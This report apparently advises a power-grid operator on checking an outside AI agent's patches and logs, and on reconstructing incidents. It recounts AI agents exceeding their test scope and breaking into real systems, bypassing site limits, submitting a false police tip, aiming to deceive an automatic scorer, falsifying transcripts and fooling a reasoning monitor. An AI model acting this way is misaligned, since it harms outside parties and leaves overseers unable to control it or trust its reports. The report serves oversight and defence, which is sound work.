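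| Agent | Original crash fixed | Related crashes fixed too | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

An operator that checked only whether the original crash still occurred would have accepted nearly all of the best agents' patches, and about four in ten of those would have been faulty. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved, and raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task hardly helped.

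A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how a patch can stop a reported crash without fixing its cause. One part of the program miscounted the items it was passing on, which made a later part crash. The developers corrected the count, while an agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. The agent's patch stopped the reported crash, but similar commands still crashed the program, and it could now give wrong answers without warning.

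These rates probably overstate the danger for an average flaw, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was away from the point where the program crashed. They also did not test Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that newer models will do better. But in an older set of 300 tasks, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which the models may have memorised. Agents may do worse on the grid operator's own program, which has no published fix to memorise.

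Human developers make the same kind of mistake. Shen and colleagues had to discard some tasks because the developers' original fix had not removed the cause. The operator should therefore apply the same checks to its own engineers' patches.

### Two well-meant changes that failed

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file to help its software recognise new attacks. The file caused the software to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

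CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed could no longer start, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The company's automatic checker had passed the file because of a bug. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages but sent files of this type to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to delay program updates.

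Installing CrowdStrike's file on a few real machines and waiting an hour would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Comparing hashes would not have helped, because every customer got exactly the file CrowdStrike meant to send. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

The second failure was at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, where the internal network for classified communication was disrupted for three days in November 2026 (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the disruption to patches for PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, and said that the patching had "caused some of these systems to not come back up". The NSA described a temporary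 degradation during scheduled routine maintenance and said that its critical capabilities remained fully operational.

*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported on the second day that NSA staff had to arrive at staggered times even after the network was working again, because logging in put the heaviest load on it. A grid operator's test of a patch should therefore include a restart and the rush of users or devices that reconnect afterwards. A copy of server 212 that restarts cleanly with one engineer logged in may still fail when 300 substations try to reach it at once.

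### The backlog and the cost of waiting

Agents now find flaws much faster than people can repair them. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the figures as of 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
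| Assessed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The stages overlap because some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws without fully assessing them. The last figure was low partly because many reports were recent and some maintainers patch without announcing it, but Anthropic also called the low figure a real problem. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

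The same could happen to the grid operator. If the agent writes 60 patches in three days and two engineers working together need half a day to review each one, the reviews will take six weeks. Most of that time goes to judging whether each fix is right, because computers do the rebuilding and hash comparison.

A recent flaw in PHP shows the danger of waiting. In 2024, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of a problem in how the language handles running out of memory. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing software or causing other problems. The team could not agree, nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, and the work stalled repeatedly over months.

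On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could exploit a flaw in PHP to run code remotely. PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October, together with one for a related flaw. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix. AP's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) reports that the FBI advised operators to take their websites offline if they could not update immediately. Companies and governments shut down hundreds of sites.

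Patching quickly also caused problems. In November PHP had to release another critical patch because one of October's fixes was incomplete, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). The NSA's outage came in the same month. The PHP Foundation called its earlier delay a structural failure, but the team had been right that changing such a central part of PHP could break things.

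Publishing a patch also makes waiting more dangerous, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. One distributor released the October fix early, and the PHP Foundation complained that attackers could then examine it while everyone else was still waiting (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The operator usually has more time if only it, its agent and the vendor know of a flaw, though another party with a similar model may find it too.

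Anthropic advises organisations to shorten their patch testing. This is good advice for an internet-facing server with a publicly known flaw, provided the operator keeps the quick checks that catch the worst failures. A trial installation and restart on one machine, for example, takes less than an hour. The operator can shorten the long waits between stages, which mainly catch slow faults such as memory leaks. If only a few internal machines can reach the server, the operator has time to keep the full procedure and can block the dangerous traffic at a gateway in the meantime.

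### Closed programs and industrial controllers

Much of the software on a grid is closed-source, so the operator cannot read the code or rebuild the program. An agent may still find a flaw in it, but usually only the manufacturer can write the patch. The operator can check the manufacturer's signature to confirm who supplied the patch. It can also test how the patch behaves, as CERT Polska did with MikroTik's fixes.

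Specialist tools can also compare the old and new program files and list the functions that changed. Attackers use the same technique to find the flaw that a patch fixes. An unexplained change in a part of the program unrelated to the flaw is a good reason to question the manufacturer. A large customer can also negotiate a supervised rebuild at the manufacturer's premises, like the one Kaspersky offered its visitors.

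Patching industrial controllers and checking the result is even harder. A controller that operates switches in a substation may run for years without a restart. Updating it can mean disconnecting the equipment it controls, so the operator may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Some controllers have built-in software that can't be read back, so no one can hash it after the update, and some can't be returned to an older version.

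Even where engineers can read a controller's program, an infected computer may show them a false version. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, altered controllers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and engineers who inspected the program from an infected computer saw the original version. Engineers therefore need to make the comparison on a clean computer that the agent has never had access to.

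The best substitute for a copy of the server is an identical spare controller on a test bench. For a protective relay, which disconnects a line when the current is dangerously high, engineers can feed in a test current and check whether the relay responds and how fast. They can run the same test on the installed relay during the shutdown, before and after the update. The test shows whether the relay still protects the line, but it does not reveal hidden functions. If the operator has no spare and cannot schedule a shutdown, it may be safer to leave the flaw in place until the next shutdown and restrict which machines can send commands to the controller.

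## Searching the record for actions outside the agreed scope

Checks on patches cover only the few hundred tool calls that change something. To find out whether the agent stayed in scope, the grid operator also has to search the other 19,000 or so, and its engineers cannot read them all. Usually, software compares every entry in the record with written rules and flags possible breaches, then people review the flagged entries and a random sample of the rest.

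### Turning the permission into rules

A person understands "find and fix flaws on these 400 servers over three days", but software needs each part of the permission as a test that an entry either passes or fails. The operator's tests might look like this:

| What the operator agreed to | What the software flags | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Work on 400 listed servers | A connection to any other machine | Gateway and network equipment |
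| Three days | Anything the agent's account does before or after | All records |
| Fixes that an engineer has approved | A changed file with no matching approval | Servers' logs, compared with the gateway's |
| No use of control network plans | Any opening of a file in the folders that hold them | Servers' logs of reads |
| Data goes abroad only to the model | A connection to any other foreign address | Network equipment |

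Most of these tests require more than the gateway's log, because a script can do things that the agent never requested. The operator can also search an old record with a new rule. If an engineer discovers a week later that server 88 held a forgotten copy of the network plans, the operator can search the record again to find out whether the agent opened it.

After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic asked the organisations that test its unreleased models to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to give the monitoring software the same scope (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The boundaries should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the agent has no internet access may be false. This is good advice for a host too, because the agent, the gateway and the later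 search would then all use the same scope.

In the tests that went wrong, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. A list of permitted network addresses would have exposed the mistake at the first connection, but a list of permitted names might not have.

Software can flag that the agent opened a network plan, but a person has to decide whether the job required it, because purpose is hard to capture in a rule. The agent may have had a good reason, such as finding out which substations would lose contact if it restarted a server.

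### Examining the flags

Suppose the rules flag 300 entries. Many will be harmless, such as a connection to a permitted server whose address changed during maintenance. For each flag, a reviewer reads the tool calls before and after it, checks the server's own log, and records whether the agent broke the rules, had permission for an exception, or did something that a badly written rule should have allowed. At ten minutes per flag, the review takes 50 hours.

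Reviewers under that kind of pressure can dismiss real problems. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct flags about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The grid operator could require two people to agree before closing a flag about a server change or data going abroad. Neither should be the engineer who approved the work.

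### How much a random sample can find

Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 actions were out of scope and no rule flagged them. If the operator picks 500 actions at random, each out-of-scope action has a 97.5% chance of being left out. The operator would miss all 20, and so find nothing wrong, about 60% of the time (0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60). With a sample of 3,000, each has an 85% chance of being left out, and the chance of missing all 20 falls to about 4% (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04).

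| Sample | Reading time at one minute each | Chance of missing all 20 breaches | Chance of missing both if there are only two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 hours | 60% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 36% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 50 hours | 4% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 167 hours | About one in a million | 25% |

Even if all 500 sampled actions are in scope, the operator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 120 of the 20,000 were out of scope. If the operator samples 3,000 actions and all are in scope, that limit falls to about 19. Reviewing each action will also probably take longer than one minute, because a tool call often makes sense only alongside the ones before it.

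Real breaches may be rarer than in this example. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview, states that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. At that rate, the grid operator's tool calls would include fewer than two breaches, and even a sample of 3,000 would probably miss them.

But the rate depends heavily on the task. In an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that come with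 general-release models were off. A run can also contain thousands of outputs, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.01%. Still, searching a grid for security flaws is closer to the institute's exercise than to ordinary office tasks.

The software can apply its rules to all 20,000 entries and find a single breach, but only if somebody anticipated that kind of breach. A random sample can turn up a kind that nobody anticipated, but will probably miss it if it is rare. When a reviewer finds such a case, the operator can write a new rule and apply it to the whole record. It also makes sense to review every entry that changed something and sample only the reads, which are far more numerous and usually less dangerous.

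### Anthropic's transcript searches

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. This prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have been able to reach the internet.

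The search found three incidents, which Anthropic reported on 30 July. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic gave more detail in September. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and had used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk from the company that shared its target's name and deleted records there. An internal research model had broken into other organisations' accounts but stopped once it identified them as real.

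These three incidents involved only six test runs. A random sample of 15% of the 141,000 transcripts, the same share as the operator's 3,000 tool calls, would have had about a 38% chance of missing all six.

The full search also missed an incident. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, the testing organisation. They revealed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A host should therefore also check that its own search covers every server, every day and every agent.

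Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from its security research team, other evaluations, training, and agents working for other agents. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then read those, which would take a person about 85 working years at one minute per transcript. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

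The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says almost no other developer could manage a forensic exercise on this scale. It adds that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A contract that gives the vendor 12 hours to report a breach is therefore of little use if the vendor takes seven months to look. Anthropic's list of what it searched also doesn't mention customers' sessions, so the reassuring result may not cover what its agents did on other organisations' networks.

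### The October disclosure and the false police tip

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more groups of cases, which the company considered significantly less severe. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

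In one case, the company had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

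Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October about a false homicide tip that its AI model had submitted to their unsolved murder website (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). More than two months had passed before anyone detected and reported the tip, and the police were angry about it (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). The police then searched the website's records and found the tip, which the site had marked as spam and never forwarded, according to their statement in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

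The police had therefore held the evidence since July without knowing that it mattered. Their record was good enough to confirm Anthropic's account and show that no detective had wasted time on the tip. But nothing in the entry identified the sender as an AI agent, so a routine search would not have found it. The grid operator is better placed because it knows the agent is there and has given it its own user account.

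Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. Anthropic had earlier advised testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for another way when a target is offline or a task is impossible. The grid operator cannot promise that every flaw has a fix, but its reviewers can pay particular attention to what the agent did after a command failed or the gateway refused a request.

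Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make it less likely to bypass site limits. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A host can often also cut off live web access when an agent only needs to reach a fixed list of servers.

### An outside view of the vendor's monitoring

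Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The report includes an appendix on how the company monitors its models in internal use. Three METR researchers reviewed the assessment in October, and their best guess was that the rating was right. But their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to the safeguards or the training.

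They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government that reads only the public version would therefore probably overestimate the monitoring.

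The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They also examined how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models, which may differ from how it monitors a customer's use.

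Some gaps in Anthropic's checks are public. Its after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all work on sensitive computing clusters, and one incident had no monitoring record, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop the models from helping to make biological weapons were off for those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. When monitoring software stops checking, it raises no flags, which looks the same as an agent behaving well. The grid operator can guard against this by adding a few known breaches to a copy of its record each day and confirming that the software flags them.

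Outside access to Anthropic has since improved. On 15 October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and it cannot veto their published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR is also investigating the four break-ins under a separate agreement. For that investigation, it has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. No foreign host is publicly known to have comparable access.

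### Using AI to read the logs

Unlike a rule, a language model can read the 20 tool calls around a flag and judge whether opening a network plan was related to fixing encryption. It can also work quickly. Anthropic searched the 481 million transcripts, and had Claude read 9.2 million of them, in less than six weeks.

When breaches are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a model reads the operator's whole record, catches 90% of the 20 breaches and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would produce 18 correct flags and about 200 false ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct, and it would still miss two breaches. If it wrongly flagged 5%, reviewers would have about 1,000 false flags to read, which could be more than they can check carefully.

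Few error rates have been published for this kind of work. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents from July. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably, and the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. A different filter, for coding agents, would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried the company most, because the monitor accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and Anthropic did not report how often the monitors raised false alarms alongside these results.

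Vendors often withhold an agent's full reasoning from hosts, but in the Mythos 5 case a reviewer might have done better without that reasoning. An AI reviewer can compare the agent's actions with what it was permitted to do and with the servers' logs without knowing what the agent believed.

The filters on Fable 5 would not help the hosts discussed here very much, because Mythos 5 runs without them. In August, Anthropic was still developing guidance for organisations that use Mythos 5. Newer models may need less monitoring. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A 30% rate would still be alarming on a power grid, and Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict real behaviour.

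The operator also has to choose whose model reads the record. It could use the vendor's own model, as Anthropic did when it used Claude to check Claude. But two models from one company may make the same mistakes, and an order like the one in June would cut off access to both the agent and its reviewer at once. A second foreign vendor's model might make different mistakes, but another company abroad would then hold the operator's passwords and network plans.

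An open-weight model on the operator's own machines avoids both problems, though it may be worse at the difficult judgements. To test it, engineers could mark the breaches they already know about in the record of the spring trial, when the agent worked on a copy of the network, and the operator could then check how many of them the model finds. If it finds nearly all of them with a manageable number of false alarms, the operator has little reason to send the record abroad.

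## Reconstructing an incident from several parties' records

If a search turns up a serious breach, or a patch brings down part of the grid, the operator has to work out what happened from records held by several organisations. The best-documented example dates from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not invited the agents or agreed a scope for their work, and OpenAI meant to keep them in an isolated test environment. But the incident shows what each party's records established after one organisation's agents acted inside another's systems.

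### How two companies found they had the same incident

Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and the two companies worked out the connection over the following week:

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Announces an intrusion by an AI agent system | Has not connected it with its own tests |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
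| 19 | Continues its investigation | Detects suspicious activity in its research systems but sees no link |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | Finds those credentials and connects the two cases |
| 21 | | Discloses its agents' role |

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The agents had stored files in an account with another online service, and OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face among them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about these credentials and learned that the intruder had taken two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says that OpenAI discovered its own part in the intrusion through this exchange. A few matching details were enough to make the connection, so neither company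 had to hand over its full logs first.

OpenAI had held relevant evidence for weeks. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages through an internal software package store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package store broke down, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They preserved its contents and fixed the flaws they knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

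OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The vendor's staff had seen the signals, but its incident response leaders did not understand what the agents' messages meant.

### What Hugging Face recovered by itself

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know which AI model had carried them out. On 27 July, the company published a reconstruction that gave times to the minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Willison (2026) calls the reconstruction extremely detailed in a post named after it, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

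*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of how it reconstructed the intrusion. The agents ran the intrusion from a machine they had taken over, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs they had left on that machine. Its investigators used these logs to identify the agents' commands, then matched the commands with entries in Hugging Face's own platform logs. The reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

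The two sets of logs complemented each other, as the harness log and the server log would on the grid, because one contained the agents' commands and the other contained traces of their effects. But Hugging Face was fortunate to get the command logs, because the agents or the machine's tenant could have deleted them. The count includes only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, and nobody knows how many others there were.

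Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. The requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the vendors' safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own equipment, so this analysis sent no attack data or credentials outside the company. The model helped decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted, and the company says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

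Hugging Face advises other organisations to test such a model and have it ready before an incident. A grid operator that relied on the vendor's model might need the vendor's permission to investigate the vendor's agent.

Hugging Face's logs were less useful for establishing why the agents had come. The company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. Investigators who later read the agents' reasoning concluded that most of them, already able to generate the solutions, mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. A host will probably need the vendor's records as well as its own to learn an agent's purpose.

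### What OpenAI's records added

Only OpenAI could identify the models. In its report, it named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI also found that the agents had been leaving one another messages since May, two months before Hugging Face noticed anything. They had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for the site, and had downloaded four private code repositories, OpenAI found. Hugging Face had determined that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests.

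Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, so these two accounts are not fully independent. Where they agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared the published reports and found OpenAI's notably less technical. Hugging Face included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report was almost all text and left out the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents, as well as the examples of their messages that its staff had shown at a conference in August. Outsiders therefore have less evidence for checking OpenAI's account.

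A third report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. Two researchers from METR, the testing organisation, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote it after working at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They also describe the agents' instructions without printing them, which partly fills the gap that Forlini pointed out. The instructions made clear that each agent should exploit only one specified flaw.

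Agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 of the investigators' roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases the investigators found were obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed more skilful falsification. A vendor might therefore hand over a misleading transcript in good faith.

Wijk and colleagues also measured how much their dataset was missing by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in the dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity. No one could have estimated that gap from the transcripts alone. Most transcripts lacked some of their agent's actions, often because the agent's container (the closed-off environment it worked in) had been reset to an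 earlier state.

Another weakness was that the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that recovering all of these would take too much time and computing power. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

### The limits of six days at the vendor

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. These limits left out the agents' activity in May and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The investigators also had no remit to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned repairs. They could not assess whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

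The end date also affected the evidence from inside the period. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, by which time agents had enough control of the system to edit or delete them relatively easily. Wijk and colleagues think material changes are unlikely, but they could not rule them out, and they had no transcripts from those last days to check.

The selection of transcripts improved over time. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their draft reports, the investigators pointed out the limitations of this arrangement, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it used a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied the 1,196 transcripts it found, some of which duplicated the first batch. If the investigation had ended after two days, its conclusions would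 have been based on a much smaller sample chosen by the company under investigation.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, so the authors paraphrased some of the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Readers can't check this, but the authors' word is better evidence than OpenAI's would be.

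The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. Its cybersecurity filters blocked some of the work at first, and OpenAI had to give them a version without the filters. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data in one early draft, and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One of their summaries did not explicitly state that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

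The investigators' independence is also open to question, as they partly acknowledge. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and it depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators write that they knew they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings. A regulator with legal powers would not need an invitation, but the nine OpenAI researchers who talked to METR might have spoken less freely to it.

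Schneier asked why US authorities were not prosecuting OpenAI under computer crime law, and said that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. In such a crisis, the vendor's lawyers or its government might well have withheld its records. The cooperation between OpenAI and Hugging Face is close to the best case, and a host cannot expect it from every foreign vendor.

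### Tracing agents without the vendor's help

Outsiders can sometimes follow an agent's activity without access to its transcripts. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to exchange messages. Six groups of independent investigators had traced them, and OpenAI had kept the matter quiet for months.

In October the press reported that agents had probed American and Canadian government websites. The evidence came from *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published on 30 September. The paper uses data from a Portuguese web archive, through which the agents had sent requests, and from a public service that scans web addresses.

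On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude hacking attempt that failed. They seemed to be looking for the answer to a question about school counsellors from a web research test that Google published. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". The tag is a good reason to suspect OpenAI, but anybody can write such a tag or run Google's test.

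The evidence linking the activity to OpenAI is weaker in the Canadian case. The archive captured 899 requests to Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June, and 13 of them contained hacking attempts. Cable and colleagues do "not confidently attribute" these to OpenAI, though they found the tactics consistent with earlier activity they had attributed to the company. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) is similarly cautious about attribution in both cases and adds that officials in both countries found no sign of compromise.

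The researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning, so they could not explain some of the requests. They could show that agents had contacted the sites and what the agents had asked for, but they would have needed the vendor's records or an admission to find out whose agents they were.

One Australian case included an admission. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

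OpenAI had identified the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and offered supporting evidence.

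The agency confirmed the flaw, which showed that OpenAI's account was possible. The agency would have needed server logs from 19 June to check what the agent had read. Those logs were 83 days old when the email arrived, so an organisation that keeps its logs for only 30 days would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's evidence.

### Putting the grid operator's records together

In the earlier example of the failed patch, restoring the service comes first, but repairs can destroy evidence. Before engineers rebuild a server, they should copy its disk and logs if they safely can. The operator should also tell the vendor and any security firm in writing to stop deleting their records, and each party should store a hash of what it preserves.

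The request to the vendor should cover the model as well as the transcript. OpenAI sensibly deactivated and locked away the research model after the intrusion, but this meant that Wijk and colleagues could not test the main model involved. A vendor can withdraw a model from use and still keep the exact version for supervised experiments.

Next, the investigators have to put the records on a common clock. In this invented example, the operator's machines agree with one another but the vendor's clock is 35 seconds fast:

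| Event | Record | Time in the record | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart command | Gateway | 01:59:30 | 01:59:30 |
| The same restart command | Vendor's transcript | 02:00:05 | 01:59:30 |
| Agent reports success | Vendor's transcript | 02:00:20 | 01:59:45 |
| Service fails | Server | 02:00:08 | 02:00:08 |

The agent reported success 23 seconds before the service failed. The uncorrected times put the report 12 seconds after the failure, which makes it look as if the agent was hiding the failure. The investigators should compare several shared events before they rely on such a correction, because a clock can drift during a three-day job.

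They can then match the remaining events, ideally starting with details that appear in more than one record, such as a file's hash or a server's name. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their connection this way. For each important finding, the investigators should note which records support it and whether those records are independent. Two logs from the harness count as one source.

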